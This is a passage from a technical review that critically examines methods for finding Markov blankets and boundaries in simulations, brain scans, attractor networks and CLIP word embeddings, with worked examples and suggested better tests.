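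The dynamic algorithm commonly labeled the balls in one of two ways. In the more frequent one, the swinging balls on either side are the object and the nearly still balls are the environment. A ball belongs to the boundary only while it briefly gains speed in a collision, so the boundary is empty most of the time. In the other, the still balls are the boundary, the ball swinging on one side is the object and the ball swinging on the other is the environment. When two or more balls had been displaced, those that moved together always shared a label.

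Both answers match how people describe the toy, either as one pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls. But this also means the cradle has no single correct boundary, even though its author knows everything about it.

In the most impressive test, Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames burning along a fuse. For each, they recorded the fuel, oxidizer and temperature at 200 locations and 800 time points, for a total of 96 million measurements. They varied the supplies of fuel and oxidizer so that some flames travelled smoothly, some pulsed and some went out. In the best solutions, the algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object and gave the boundary one role at the front of the zone and another at the back. The labels moved along the fuse with the flame, and in the example they show, the object disappeared at about the time the flame died. The algorithm used about 6 of the 12 available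 hidden dimensions and 7 of the 12 roles.

The algorithm sometimes identified the burned fuse behind the flame as the object, which was a less sensible answer. The rule for choosing among runs rejected those solutions because their bound was lower. This is useful evidence, because the preference for a simple, well-fitting model picked the division that a person would pick. The hidden variables were harder to interpret. The object's own variable followed the release of heat, while the environment's variable best tracked the flame's position.

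The third system, the Lorenz attractor, is a standard example of chaos in which a point circles one of two lobes and switches between them unpredictably. The only observation was the point's position in three dimensions. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near the left lobe, "environment" near the right lobe and "boundary" in between. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a phase transition. The result is hard to call a boundary between parts of a system, because there is only one element, which can't be inside and outside at once. The labels divide the positions the point can occupy, so the result is closer to a geometric boundary than to a statistical one.

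The simulated cell comes from Particle Lenia, an artificial-life program in which particles attract and repel one another. Randomly arranged particles form a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grows rotating structures that look like flagella. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm used 5: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The two membrane labels describe the same membrane at different times, and the two nucleus labels describe the same nucleus at different times. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels. As with the Lorenz attractor, the labels separate phases of behaviour as well as things.

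Beck and Ramstead do not score any of these results against known labels. They judge the algorithm's labels correct because the labels match human intuition. This is a reasonable first check, but it gives no error rate to compare with another method. They could have measured accuracy for the fuse, for example, because the simulation determines which points are burning.

### What the modeller chose in advance

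The method needs no labelled examples, but the modeller must still choose the elements, what to measure about each, the maximum number of objects, and how many hidden dimensions and roles to use. For the simulated cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed one role per hidden variable to encourage compact objects. The dynamics are linear, and every element belongs to exactly one group at a time. In the general model, the boundary's state influences how labels change, but Beck and Ramstead tested a version without this link to keep the computation manageable.

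They acknowledge that these simplifications make the fitted model unreliable for prediction. The model treats nonlinear effects as noise, and without new data its labels soon drift towards an uninformative state.

Choices made in advance can outweigh the data. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* extends the algorithm by adding requirements, such as how warm the outside of a cup should be. Each simulated cup has 30 locations, with seven measurements at each of 50 times. For the same double-walled cup, the requirements for an espresso cup most often gave a blanket of 3 locations, and those for a travel mug gave one of 21. The requirements are meant to have this influence, and the paper describes the experiments as an illustration rather than an empirical validation. Its simplified program also departs from the definition of a blanket, because it assigns each location by comparing its average measurements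 with those of each group, which ignores the order of events in time.

### Unsupervised Agent Discovery

Gunnar Zarncke's Unsupervised Agent Discovery, from December 2025, groups recorded variables and then checks each group for leakage. Zarncke tested it by simulating simple agents, each a small state machine, in a shared environment and recording all their variables without labeling which belonged to which agent.

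The program first discards variables that hardly change. It then computes the mutual information between the others and joins the most closely related ones, step by step, until N clusters remain. Each cluster is a candidate agent. The program tests whether, given the cluster's present state, its next state is independent of the next state of everything else:

P(i′, e′ | i, s, a) = P(i′ | i, s, a) P(e′ | i, s, a),

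up to a small tolerance. If the clusters fail, the program reduces N, which merges some of them, and tries again. Once they pass, it labels each cluster's variables as sensory, active or internal, and counts the rest as external.

It makes sense that such a test can succeed for deterministic state machines, because their current state and inputs determine their next state. The test also improves on a built-in blanket, because a proposed division can fail. But when a division fails, the algorithm always merges clusters, and a single cluster containing every variable has nothing outside it to leak to. The procedure therefore has no clear way to conclude that a system contains no agents.

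Zarncke's simulations exposed several failures. Agents that share resources or otherwise interact soon merge into one, because they aren't independent. Loosening the tolerance only partly helps. Suppose two agents share 0.05 nats through a common resource, and one of them has a sensor that also shares 0.05 nats with the rest of that agent. A tolerance of 0.01 nats merges the agents, while a tolerance of 0.1 nats keeps them apart but also allows a boundary that leaves out the sensor. Whether something is a single agent presumably depends on more than how much information crosses its boundary.

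The algorithm also counts identical agents as one. Zarncke's example is a set of solar panels that are far apart but respond to the same sunlight in the same way. The clustering step uses unconditional mutual information, so a common cause is enough to group them. The leakage test can't correct this, because two systems that are each separate from the rest are also separate when taken together. This failure is likely to be common in neural networks, which contain many near-copies and many units that respond to the same inputs.

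A third problem is that the program needs a lot of data to correctly classify variables that rarely change. A variable that is on in one sample out of 1,000 has an entropy of only 0.0079 nats, and it can't share more information than that with anything. With a tolerance of 0.01 nats, placing it inside or outside any boundary would therefore not fail the test. Zarncke had to redesign his state machines to avoid rare changes. This isn't possible with sparse autoencoders, because they are trained to keep each dictionary entry inactive for most inputs.

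The search is also combinatorial in the number of variables. Zarncke argues that an efficient method should exist because people are fairly good at picking out agents in complex scenes. This gives some reason for hope, but people rely on a lot of prior knowledge about what agents look like, which the method tries to do without. He also warns that the method could put the boundary in the wrong place if a common cause is unrecorded or an agent changes its behaviour during the recording. He does not claim that the method can yet find agents in real data, and the Foresight Institute's page *Gunnar Zarncke* lists developing such a method as the aim of a 2026 project.

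### Blankets around empty space

A leakage test that works perfectly could still pick out things that aren't objects. The clearest evidence is Pearson's simulation of self-replicating chemical spots. The spots have visible boundaries, so he first located these from the concentration of one chemical, then tested whether they were blankets. Thin boundaries failed to separate inside from outside, so he conditioned on a band of the surrounding chemicals as well and measured the leakage between the spot and a ring beyond the band.

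He then repeated the measurement on discs of the same size in places where there was no spot. The leakage, in nats, was as follows:

| Width of the band | None (flux across the edge only) | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Spots** | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| **Empty discs** | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative values are estimation error. A spot has a radius of about 21 pixels, and a band roughly that thick is a good blanket for it, but empty discs have good blankets that are thinner. When chemicals spread only by diffusion, any sufficiently thick band separates what it surrounds from what lies beyond. Searching this simulation for regions with low leakage would therefore provide no basis for selecting the spots over empty discs.

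Pearson also got a false pass on the test when he conditioned on seven rings that overlapped the outside region. The leakage fell from 0.134 to 0.001 nats, but the rings explained about 90% of the variation in the outside variable, so conditioning on them was mostly conditioning on that variable itself. A noisy copy of the outside variable reduced the leakage almost as much. Anyone who tests blankets in a network with many near-copies should check for this error.

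Leakage that declines gradually with distance suggests that a yes-or-no boundary may be the wrong thing to look for. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, instead gives every point in space a density from 0, where inside and outside are fully coupled, to 1, where they are fully separate. This density is relative to an observer and a scale of observation. One simple measure of this kind would be the share of the dependence that a blanket removes, which would be 0.87 for the noisy reading of the Gaussian chain's blanket.

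A graded measure avoids an arbitrary cutoff and would represent partial blankets more accurately. But it would not have singled out Pearson's spots, because the empty discs would also have scored highly. Possati illustrates the theory with simulations, but no one has yet tested whether density recovers boundaries known in advance. The measure also requires a space in which every point has surroundings, and the units of a network layer are not arranged in such a space.

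### From a burning fuse to a network layer

The number of units in a layer may not be the main obstacle to using these methods on neural networks. In Beck and Ramstead's model, each element has its own sequence of labels, and the elements affect one another only through the hidden variables. The computation needed to update the labels therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of elements, so going from 200 locations on a fuse to 4,096 units in a layer takes only about 20 times as much. Methods that measure leakage directly scale less well. Pearson's simulation has about two million variables, but he had to reduce the inside and the outside of each spot to one average each because his estimator could not handle the full fields.

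The larger obstacle is that the simulations have properties that learned representations mostly lack. Heat on a fuse reaches only nearby points, so a thin boundary can separate the flame from everything else, but a unit in one layer of a neural network can influence every unit in the next. Modeling the flame takes only about six hidden dimensions, whereas a language model may represent many thousands of features. Each point on the fuse is either burning or not, so one label per point is enough. Under superposition, a single unit helps represent several features, so an algorithm that must put each unit into one group would group some units wrongly however much data it had.

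Dictionary entries from a sparse autoencoder would suit the one-label assumption better, but they would bring back the problem of rarely active variables. The dynamic algorithm also requires a sequence in which the same elements change under roughly constant rules, and neither successive layers nor successive words fit that description well.

People could also check the simulation results by eye. Beck and Ramstead knew what a flame is, so they could tell that the solution that labelled the burned fuse was wrong. If the algorithm returned two different partitions of a language model's activations, as it did for the five balls of the cradle, nobody could choose between them by looking.

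A fairer test for neural networks would use a trained network whose parts are known. For example, a researcher could train two small networks on unrelated tasks, shuffle their units into one list and use an algorithm to separate them. They could then add connections between the two networks, feed them related inputs, and finally rotate the activations so that each recorded variable mixed units from both. The point at which the algorithm failed would roughly indicate how much interaction and superposition it can handle. None of the simulations described here contains a trained network, so that point is still unknown.

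## Blankets in brain data and brain-inspired networks

Friston and his collaborators have applied the particular partition to a brain scan, to standard equations for neurons, and to artificial networks built around it. These systems are closer to learned representations than flames or swinging balls are. In each case, though, the researchers derived the blanket from a pattern of influences they had estimated or assumed, rather than from a test of independence.

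### Partitioning a brain scan

The main attempt to use real data is *Parcels and particles* (Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2021). It uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. In the scanner, one volunteer looked at a fixed point, at still dots or at dots moving outwards, sometimes while watching for changes in the dots' speed. The recording has 360 scans, one every 3.22 seconds.

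They first merged neighbouring points of the image into 1,024 small regions and summarized each region by a single time series. They then fitted a linear model,

dx/dt = Jx + noise,

where each entry of J is the direct influence of one region on another. The model also allows for the delay between neural activity and the change in blood oxygen.

J has 1,048,576 entries, but the recording contains only 368,640 numbers, so the fit depends heavily on prior assumptions. Friston and colleagues assumed that regions more than 32 mm apart don't influence each other, except for matching places in the two hemispheres, which they treated as neighbours. They also assumed that connections run both ways. For each pair of regions, they deleted both connections if this made the model at least 20 times more probable. This removed nearly 60% of the estimated connections.

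The remaining connections form a graph of which regions influence which, and the partition follows from it:

1. Choose the most densely connected region that has not yet been assigned, and make it an internal state.
2. Put its parents, its children and its children's other parents in its blanket. The region and its blanket form one particle.
3. Repeat until every region belongs to a particle.
4. Discard the internal states, and summarize each particle's blanket by up to eight slowly changing patterns of activity. These patterns are the variables for the next level, where the procedure starts again.

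Suppose seven regions lie in a row and each influences its immediate neighbours. If region 4 is the internal state, regions 3 and 5 belong to the blanket because they are its parents and children. Regions 2 and 6 also belong because they are the other parents of regions 3 and 5, which leaves regions 1 and 7 outside. Regions 3 and 5 count as active states, since nothing outside influences them directly, and regions 2 and 6 count as sensory states. One particle in the real data had 1 internal, 29 active and 44 sensory states, and covered much of the visual cortex.

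Repeating the procedure reduced the whole brain to a single particle in four levels:

| Level | Variables to be grouped | Particles | Typical time for activity to decay | Rough size of a particle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | points of the image | 1,024 | 1 second | a few millimetres |
| 2 | 1,024 | 57 | up to 10 seconds | a cortical area |
| 3 | 296 | 5 | 5 to 10 seconds | a lobe |
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 10 seconds | the whole brain |

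Some of these results agree with what neuroscientists already knew. For example, one third-level pattern, centred on the visual cortex, followed the moving dots very closely. But several other results come largely from the method. Activity slows down from level to level because the procedure keeps only the slow patterns. Most second-level particles cover matching areas on the left and right, but the model allowed long connections only between such areas.

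### Does the procedure test for a blanket?

Friston and colleagues identify each blanket from the zeros in J, but do not check whether the internal region's activity is independent of the outside once the blanket is known. They also assumed many of the zeros. The data did support short connections, since models that allowed influence over about 18 mm fitted best after a penalty for complexity. But the assumptions ruled out a region 50 mm away in the same hemisphere as a parent or child of the internal region, whatever the scans showed.

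Whether zeros in J are enough depends on the kind of blanket. In the row of seven regions, regions 2 and 4 both influence region 3, so conditioning on region 3's history alone would make regions 2 and 4 dependent. Because the procedure also puts region 2 in the blanket, the histories of regions 1 and 4 are independent given the blanket's history, provided that each region's noise is independent of the others'. The procedure therefore gives a sensible blanket over paths in the fitted model.

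Zeros in J generally don't guarantee a blanket at a single moment unless the couplings are symmetric, and here they were not. In about 4% of the connected pairs, one region excited the other and was inhibited by it in return. The steady-state blankets are therefore probably only approximate. At the higher levels they may not exist at all, because some of the patterns have negative decay times. In the linear model, such patterns grow exponentially without limit, so the system has no steady state. Friston and colleagues recognize that this growth can't continue in a brain and attribute it to the linear approximation.

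At the first level, they could have used the fitted J to calculate how much leakage the model implies. Testing the real brain would be harder because each region's signal averages over very many neurons, and unrecorded activity can make two regions dependent whatever the blanket contains.

The partition is also fixed for the whole recording, although the experimenters designed the task to change how strongly visual areas influence one another. Beck and Ramstead found a similar problem with Newton's cradle, where a static method returned the same object regardless of how many balls were moving.

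Friston and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that a system has "a vast number" of such partitions. Choosing a different first region, or allowing more internal states per particle, would change the result. They had hoped to produce a practical tool for simplifying brain scans, but found the theory too involved, particularly the question of uniqueness. They present the analysis of one person as a proof of principle and warn that a different task might give different particles.

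Some later claims are less cautious. Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020), working in the same research programme, cite an early version of the fMRI analysis in *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* as evidence that brain regions form "Markovian 'parcels'". This overstates the result, because the procedure would have divided almost any sparse graph into particles with blankets.

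### Blankets in the equations of neurons

A blanket is easier to justify when the equations are known. In *Markov blankets in the brain*, Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020) label the variables in standard models of neural activity as internal, active, sensory or external, but present no new data.

Their simplest example is a pair of connected neurons. Each has a voltage and a conductance, which describes how easily charged particles flow through its membrane. From the point of view of the receiving neuron, the equations are

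di/dt = (1/τ)(A_i σ(s) − 2i − a/τ)

da/dt = i

de/dt = (1/τ)(A_e σ(a) − 2e − s/τ)

ds/dt = e.

Here i and a are the receiving neuron's conductance and voltage, and e and s are the sending neuron's. The function σ turns a voltage into a firing rate, τ sets the speed of the response, and A_i and A_e are connection strengths. Neither conductance appears in the equation for the other, so the two voltages form the blanket.

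Hipólito and colleagues stress that the blanket follows the dynamics rather than the anatomy. It differs from the cell membrane because the receiving neuron's sensory state is the voltage of another cell. They apply the same labels to an experiment in which a researcher injects current into a neuron. The current is the sensory state, the ion channels are the internal states, the neuron's voltage is the active state, and the researcher is the external state.

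As written, the equations contain no noise, which makes the blanket nearly trivial over time. The second equation sets the conductance equal to the rate at which the voltage changes, so the voltage's history determines the conductance exactly. The equations still describe which variables influence which, but any deterministic system can have the resulting kind of independence.

At the next scale, the units are cortical columns, small vertical blocks of the brain's outer layer. The model divides each column into four populations of cells. For two connected columns, the internal and external states are the populations that send signals only within their own column but can receive them from the other. The cells near the surface of one column are the active states, and the deep cells of the other column are the sensory states.

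At the largest scale, that of networks spanning the brain, Hipólito and colleagues treat the visual networks as internal, two attention networks as active, the default mode network (which is most active when a person is at rest) as sensory, and the sensorimotor network as external. They say one could equally swap the internal and external labels, and that readers should not take the specific anatomy too seriously. The example therefore illustrates how the labels could apply, but it is not evidence that the default mode network screens off one part of the brain from another.

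Hipólito and colleagues also claim, more generally, that no single scale is the right one. A researcher who chooses neurons as the units will get different blankets from one who chooses columns. This seems correct, but it limits what blankets can settle, because two scientists who disagree about whether a component of the brain is a column or a whole network can each point to a blanket. Hipólito and colleagues acknowledge too that in most practical settings the equations are unknown and researchers have to estimate the influences, which brings back the difficulties of the fMRI analysis.

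### Blankets that form around a stimulus

Ramstead and colleagues simulated 256 neurons to show how a blanket might form temporarily. They started from the "neuronal packet hypothesis", the idea that neurons represent something in the world by forming a group with a Markov blanket around it.

The simulated neurons move about on a plane. Each assigns probabilities to four identities: an internal or blanket member of group A, or an internal or blanket member of group B. It broadcasts these probabilities as signals that fade with distance. Each identity has expected distances from the others. For example, the expected distance from an internal member of A to the members of B is about twice the distance to its own group's blanket. A neuron whose signals don't match these expectations changes its probabilities, moves, or does both.

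A stimulus introduced at time step 10 gave the neurons inside one area evidence that they belonged to A and the rest evidence that they belonged to B. The neurons at the centre of the stimulus became the inside of A, and those at its edges became A's blanket. The nearest members of B formed a second blanket around A.

At step 200, the researchers moved the stimulus. The first blanket gradually dissolved and another formed at the new location. The second blanket took longer to form than the first because the neurons there were already established as part of B. In a variant where the old and new stimuli overlapped, the new blanket formed faster because the neurons in the overlap could keep their identities.

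The simulation shows that simple local rules can make a boundary form, dissolve and form again elsewhere. But Ramstead and colleagues wrote the layout of two groups and two blankets into every neuron's expectations, and the stimulus determines only where that layout appears. The simulation therefore doesn't show that neurons would develop blankets by themselves.

They also state that the inside of each group is independent of the other group given its blanket, but they don't report measuring this. In their equations, a signal's strength at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2). It falls to 14% at a distance of 2 and 0.03% at a distance of 4, but never reaches zero, so every neuron directly influences every other, if only slightly, and the blanket is approximate at best. Moving the stimulus adds another dependence because it changes the membership of both groups at once.

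Even so, the simulation would be a useful test for dynamic detection methods. Each neuron's identity is known at every step, so one could hide the identities and measure how many of them an algorithm recovers.

### An attractor network from nested partitions

The most recent of these studies, Spisak and Friston's *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025), starts from the partition and derives an attractor network that learns. Attractor networks use attractors, the patterns of activity they tend to settle into, as memories. Spisak and Friston assume that a system's internal states themselves divide into smaller particles, each with its own blanket. They call this a deep particular partition.

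In their version, each small particle i has an internal state x_i between −1 and 1. It receives a sensory state J_ij x_j from particle j, where J_ij is the strength of the connection. They add up these inputs and a bias b_i, which carries any outside evidence:

θ_i = b_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j.

Minimizing free energy then makes the average value of x_i equal to L(θ_i), where L(θ) = coth θ − 1/θ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The individual values of x_i vary randomly around this average. Changing the connections to reduce free energy gives the learning rule

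change in J_ij ∝ (x_i − L(θ_i)) x_j.

A connection therefore changes only to the extent that the network failed to predict the activity. If x_i is 0.8, x_j is 0.5 and the predicted value of x_i is 0.6, the change is proportional to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A simple Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, would give 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because the network learns mainly what its existing memories don't explain, its attractors tend to become orthogonal, meaning they overlap very little.

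Spisak and Friston trained a network of 25 units on two images with a correlation of 0.77. Its attractors had a correlation of −0.19, and the network could combine them to reconstruct a third image. They then trained networks on one example of each handwritten digit and tested them on 1,787 unseen digits. With very little randomness during training, the attractors copied the training images. With a lot of randomness, the network had only one attractor. At intermediate levels, the attractors were nearly orthogonal and the network did well on both old and new digits, although in one example the digits 5 and 7 shared an attractor.

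When the digits 1, 2 and 3 always arrived in the same order, the network learned asymmetric connections and later replayed the sequence without any input. Another network ran for 50,000 steps without input while its connections continued to change, and it kept most of its abilities. The largest demonstration used 4,096 units and 400 photographs of faces, which the network could recover from very noisy versions.

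None of these results is evidence that a learning system develops blankets, because the blankets were there before training. The blankets are also trivial as statistical boundaries. The sensory state between two units is J_ij x_j, so conditioning on it determines x_j exactly whenever the connection isn't zero, even in a network with random connections.

The network's performance doesn't support the assumption of nested blankets either, because with symmetric connections the derived update rule defines a familiar kind of attractor network, a continuous relative of the Ising model, which researchers can build without mentioning blankets. The derivation may still help explain why such a rule makes sense.

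It is more informative to leave out the sensory states and ask which units screen off a given unit from the rest. With symmetric connections, these are all the units connected to it, as in an Ising model. In the network trained on faces, any unit can connect to any other, so a unit's Markov boundary could contain all 4,095 others. Spisak and Friston report that training on randomly ordered data makes the connections sparse, but every unit with a nonzero connection, however weak, is still in the boundary.

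The orthogonal attractors are a geometric result. Each attractor is a point in activation space, and the region from which the network settles into it has a boundary in that space. Two attractors can be perfectly orthogonal even when every unit takes part in both, and then no group of units belongs to one memory alone.

Spisak and Friston suggest looking for orthogonal attractors in brain data as a sign that the theory applies. A related project, *Functional connectivity-based attractor dynamics of the human brain*, builds similar networks from the measured correlations between brain regions. In analyses of seven datasets, these networks could reconstruct and predict brain activity at rest, during tasks and in brain disorders, and Spisak and Friston report that the attractors were largely orthogonal. This fits their prediction, but it may simply result from how the networks are built. The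 principal patterns (eigenvectors) of any symmetric matrix of correlations can be chosen to be orthogonal, so attractors that resemble them would be nearly orthogonal whether or not the brain minimizes free energy or contains any Markov blankets.

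## Markov boundaries of word embeddings

A trained model gives each word in its vocabulary a fixed vector, so researchers can look for boundaries between words by comparing their vectors, without recording any activity. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023) did early work on this idea in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*. They asked which words separate the meaning of a given word from the rest of the vocabulary. In one of their examples, "eggplant" and "tomato" are independent given "vegetable". The two words have similar meanings because both name vegetables, and little else connects them.

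### Partial orthogonality

Independence between two meanings is hard to define directly, so Jiang and colleagues start from rules that any sensible notion of conditional independence should obey. For example, if "eggplant" is independent of "tomato" given "vegetable", then "tomato" must also be independent of "eggplant" given "vegetable". They then choose a relation between vectors that obeys these rules and call it partial orthogonality.

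Two word vectors are partially orthogonal given some other words if they are perpendicular after one projects out those words. Projecting out a set of words means subtracting from a vector its best approximation by a weighted sum of their vectors. What remains is the residual. For example, let

vegetable = (1, 0, 0), eggplant = (0.8, 0.6, 0), tomato = (0.8, 0, 0.6).

Each vector has length 1, so the dot product of any two equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. "Eggplant" and "tomato" have a cosine similarity of 0.64. Subtracting 0.8 times "vegetable" from each leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), which are perpendicular.

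These numbers are the same as in the Gaussian chain E – B – I, with "vegetable" as the blanket. The calculation is the same as for a partial correlation, except that dot products between word vectors replace covariances between variables. Partial orthogonality matches conditional independence exactly in one artificial case. Suppose someone draws a random vector whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and takes its dot product with each word vector. Two of these dot products are conditionally independent given some others exactly when the corresponding words are partially orthogonal given the words for those others.

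Real activations are not Gaussian noise of this kind, so partial orthogonality between words does not imply statistical independence between activations. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this for ordinary orthogonality. A model's output can depend statistically on a concept even if their vectors are perpendicular. For example, the horizontal and vertical axes are perpendicular, but if points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, a point whose horizontal coordinate is 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0.

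A Markov boundary based on partial orthogonality is an algebraic analogue of the statistical Markov boundary, defined over words. It is unrelated to Friston's particular partition, because a list of word vectors has no dynamics and no sensory or active states.

One advantage of the algebraic version is that two words can't matter jointly if neither matters alone, because a vector perpendicular to two others is perpendicular to every linear combination of them. A search that adds one variable at a time therefore can't fail here the way it does in the matching coins example.

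### Exact boundaries when words outnumber dimensions

By analogy with the statistical definition, a set of words is a Markov boundary of a target word if the target is partially orthogonal to all remaining words given the set, and no proper subset has this property. Such boundaries always exist, but they are of little use in a large vocabulary.

The problem already appears in a plane. Let the target be v = (2, 1), and let the other three vectors be

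a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (1, 1).

No single vector is enough. Projecting out a, for instance, leaves (0, 1) for v and also (0, 1) for both b and c, so the residuals are parallel instead of perpendicular. But any two of the three vectors span the plane, so projecting them out leaves nothing of v:

v = 2a + b = a + c = 2c − b.

A zero residual is perpendicular to every vector, so {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} are all Markov boundaries of v. The intersection property fails, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among the three pairs.

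Jiang and colleagues prove that projecting a word's embedding onto the span of any of its Markov boundaries gives the same vector, even when the boundaries differ. If a set is a blanket, the target's residual after projection onto the set is perpendicular to the set and to the residual of every other word. It is therefore perpendicular to the whole space that the other words span, so the target's projection onto any blanket equals its projection onto all the other words together.

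If the target is a weighted sum of other words' vectors, its projection is the target itself, so every boundary just reconstructs it. This is true of almost any word when there are far more words than dimensions. Jiang and colleagues used 49,815 words, while the vectors in a small version of CLIP, the model they studied, have 512 dimensions. If the vectors are in general position, meaning that no 512 of them lie in a smaller subspace, then any 512 other words form a boundary of the target, even if their meanings are unrelated to it. "Eggplant", for example, would have boundaries made entirely of legal terms or the names of rivers. The number of such 512-word boundaries for each target has more than 1,200 digits.

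### Generalized Markov boundaries

To get smaller and more meaningful sets, Jiang and colleagues relax the definition. A generalized Markov boundary of a target v is a minimal set of words M for which

average over u of cos(r_v, r_u) = 0,

where u runs over all words other than the target and the members of M, and r_v and r_u are the residuals of v and u after projecting out M. Individual words may remain similar to the target as long as the positive and negative similarities cancel.

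Even this condition would take too long to check for every possible set, so they use an approximate algorithm:

1. Choose some words at random and project out the space they span.
2. Measure how similar the target's residual is to the residual of every other word.
3. Repeat with new random words, and keep the K words that remain most similar to the target on average. These are the candidates.
4. Search the subsets of the candidates for one that brings the average residual similarity as close to zero as possible.

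The random projections remove directions that most words share, making similarities specific to the target easier to see. With ten candidates, the last step involves 1,024 subsets, few enough for a computer to check them all. K is the number of candidates, and the final set may contain fewer words.

### The tests on CLIP

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, and its text encoder turns any word into a vector. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the average residual similarity fell from 0.345 with one candidate to 0.008 with ten. For common nouns, the top matches were somewhat closer in meaning to the target after projection, with semantic similarity rising from 0.343 to 0.422.

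Much of the drop to 0.008 could come from the overall shape of CLIP's embedding space. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) reports that CLIP's text vectors are clustered so tightly that a label is typically more similar to unrelated texts than to a picture of what it names. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe the text vectors as lying on a cone. They found that the similarities between pairs of captions cluster at positive values, and they subtract the average vector from each word's vector before using it.

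An artificial vocabulary without any semantic structure shows how much a cone can contribute. Suppose every pair of words has the same cosine similarity c. After one projects out any k words, the similarity between two of the remaining words is

c / (1 + kc).

If c is 0.53, projecting out one word leaves 0.345, as in the experiment. Further words have the following effect:

| Words projected out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
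| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Similarity left between any two others** | 0.53 | 0.345 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Ten arbitrary words would thus produce about three quarters of the reported fall. This fraction is only a rough estimate, because the comparison assumes that word vectors are more uniform than they really are and that the algorithm uses all ten candidates. Jiang and colleagues do not report how much randomly chosen sets of words would reduce the average, which would have settled the question.

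Some of the remaining decline comes from the search itself. Every subset of the first nine candidates is also a subset of the first ten, so adding a candidate can't make the best result worse. The figures show that the algorithm can meet its own criterion with few words, but not that those words are semantically special.

The category test is closer to the original question. Jiang and colleagues found that projecting out the word for a category reduced the similarity between its members more than projecting out random subspaces did. This fits the idea that "vegetable" accounts for much of what "eggplant" and "tomato" share.

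However, a random subspace is a weak control. If two members have a similarity of t, and some third word has a similarity of s to each of them, then projecting out the third word changes their similarity to

(t − s²) / (1 − s²).

This is always less than t (unless s is 0 or t is 1), and it falls as s increases. With t = 0.85, a word with s = 0.7 lowers the similarity to 0.71, and one with s = 0.8 lowers it to 0.58. For a given s, the result is the same whether the word is "vegetable" or the name of another vegetable, such as "cucumber". Category words may therefore do better than random ones just because they are closer to the category's members. A fairer test would compare "vegetable" with other words that are equally close to both "eggplant" and "tomato".

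### What an average of zero can hide

The relaxed definition is weaker than it may seem, because an average of cosines is itself a single dot product:

average cosine = (r_v / |r_v|) · m,

where m is the average of the other words' residuals after scaling each to length 1. A generalized boundary therefore only has to make the target's residual perpendicular to one vector, m. The exact definition requires it to be perpendicular to the residual of every remaining word. In a space of 512 dimensions, the relaxed condition says nothing about the other 511 directions.

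Strong similarities can easily remain when the average is near zero. Suppose that after projection, 100 words outside the supposed boundary still have a similarity of 0.6 to the target, and the other 49,700 or so have a similarity of −0.0012. The average is then about zero. An average of 0.008 could mean that about 660 words have a similarity of 0.6, if the rest of the vocabulary is perpendicular to the target.

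The condition can also hold without any boundary words. As *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) notes, word vectors that are spread evenly in all directions have an average cosine similarity of zero. In such a space, the empty set would be the generalized boundary of every word, even of words with many synonyms. Subtracting the average vector from every word's vector, as Bhalla and colleagues do, has a similar effect, because the shifted vectors add up to zero and each word's average dot product with the whole vocabulary is therefore zero. This step could leave many generalized boundaries almost empty while largely preserving the relations between meanings.

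A better criterion would average the squares of the residual similarities, so that positive and negative values can't cancel. Perfect orthogonality is unrealistic, but random directions provide a baseline. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/512, or about 0.002, which corresponds to a typical similarity of 0.044. A researcher could look for the smallest set of words that brings the target's average squared similarity near this level, report the largest similarities that remain, and compare the result with those for random words and for the target's nearest neighbours, using sets of the same size.

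Measured by leakage, the generalized boundaries that Jiang and colleagues found are not even approximate Markov blankets. In the artificial Gaussian case, where partial orthogonality and conditional independence coincide, the readings for the other 49,814 words determine the target's reading exactly, but those for the ten words in the boundary do not. The leakage given those ten words is therefore infinite, however close to zero their average residual similarity is.

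These sets are better described as short lists of words that account for the target's average similarity to the vocabulary, so "boundary" seems too strong a word for them. Such a list may still help a researcher guess what an unfamiliar vector represents, which is closer to the "uncovering meanings" of the paper's title. But different lists could help equally well, because many subsets can satisfy one averaged condition and near-synonyms can replace each other.

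Bhalla and colleagues look for a good reconstruction directly, approximating CLIP's vector for an image by a weighted sum of about 10 to 30 entries from a list of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases. They remove near-duplicates from the list and allow only positive weights, so that a picture can't be explained as the negative of "tiger". Image classification with the resulting vectors is almost as accurate as with the originals, even though the cosine similarity between the two is not very high. They don't claim that the method separates a word from the rest of the vocabulary.

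### Vectors built to preserve independences

Jiang and colleagues also consider the reverse problem, which starts with random variables whose conditional independences are known and assigns each variable a vector so that partial orthogonality reflects those independences. They call such an assignment an independence-preserving embedding and prove that it can exist in general, without assuming that the variables are Gaussian.

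The construction starts with a matrix that serves as the precision matrix. It has a row and a column for each variable, 1s on the diagonal, a small nonzero number wherever two variables belong to each other's Markov boundaries, and zeros elsewhere. One then inverts the matrix and chooses vectors whose dot products equal the entries of the inverse. Two vectors are partially orthogonal given all the others exactly when the original matrix has a zero for that pair, just as two Gaussian variables are conditionally independent given all the others exactly when the corresponding entry of their precision matrix is zero.

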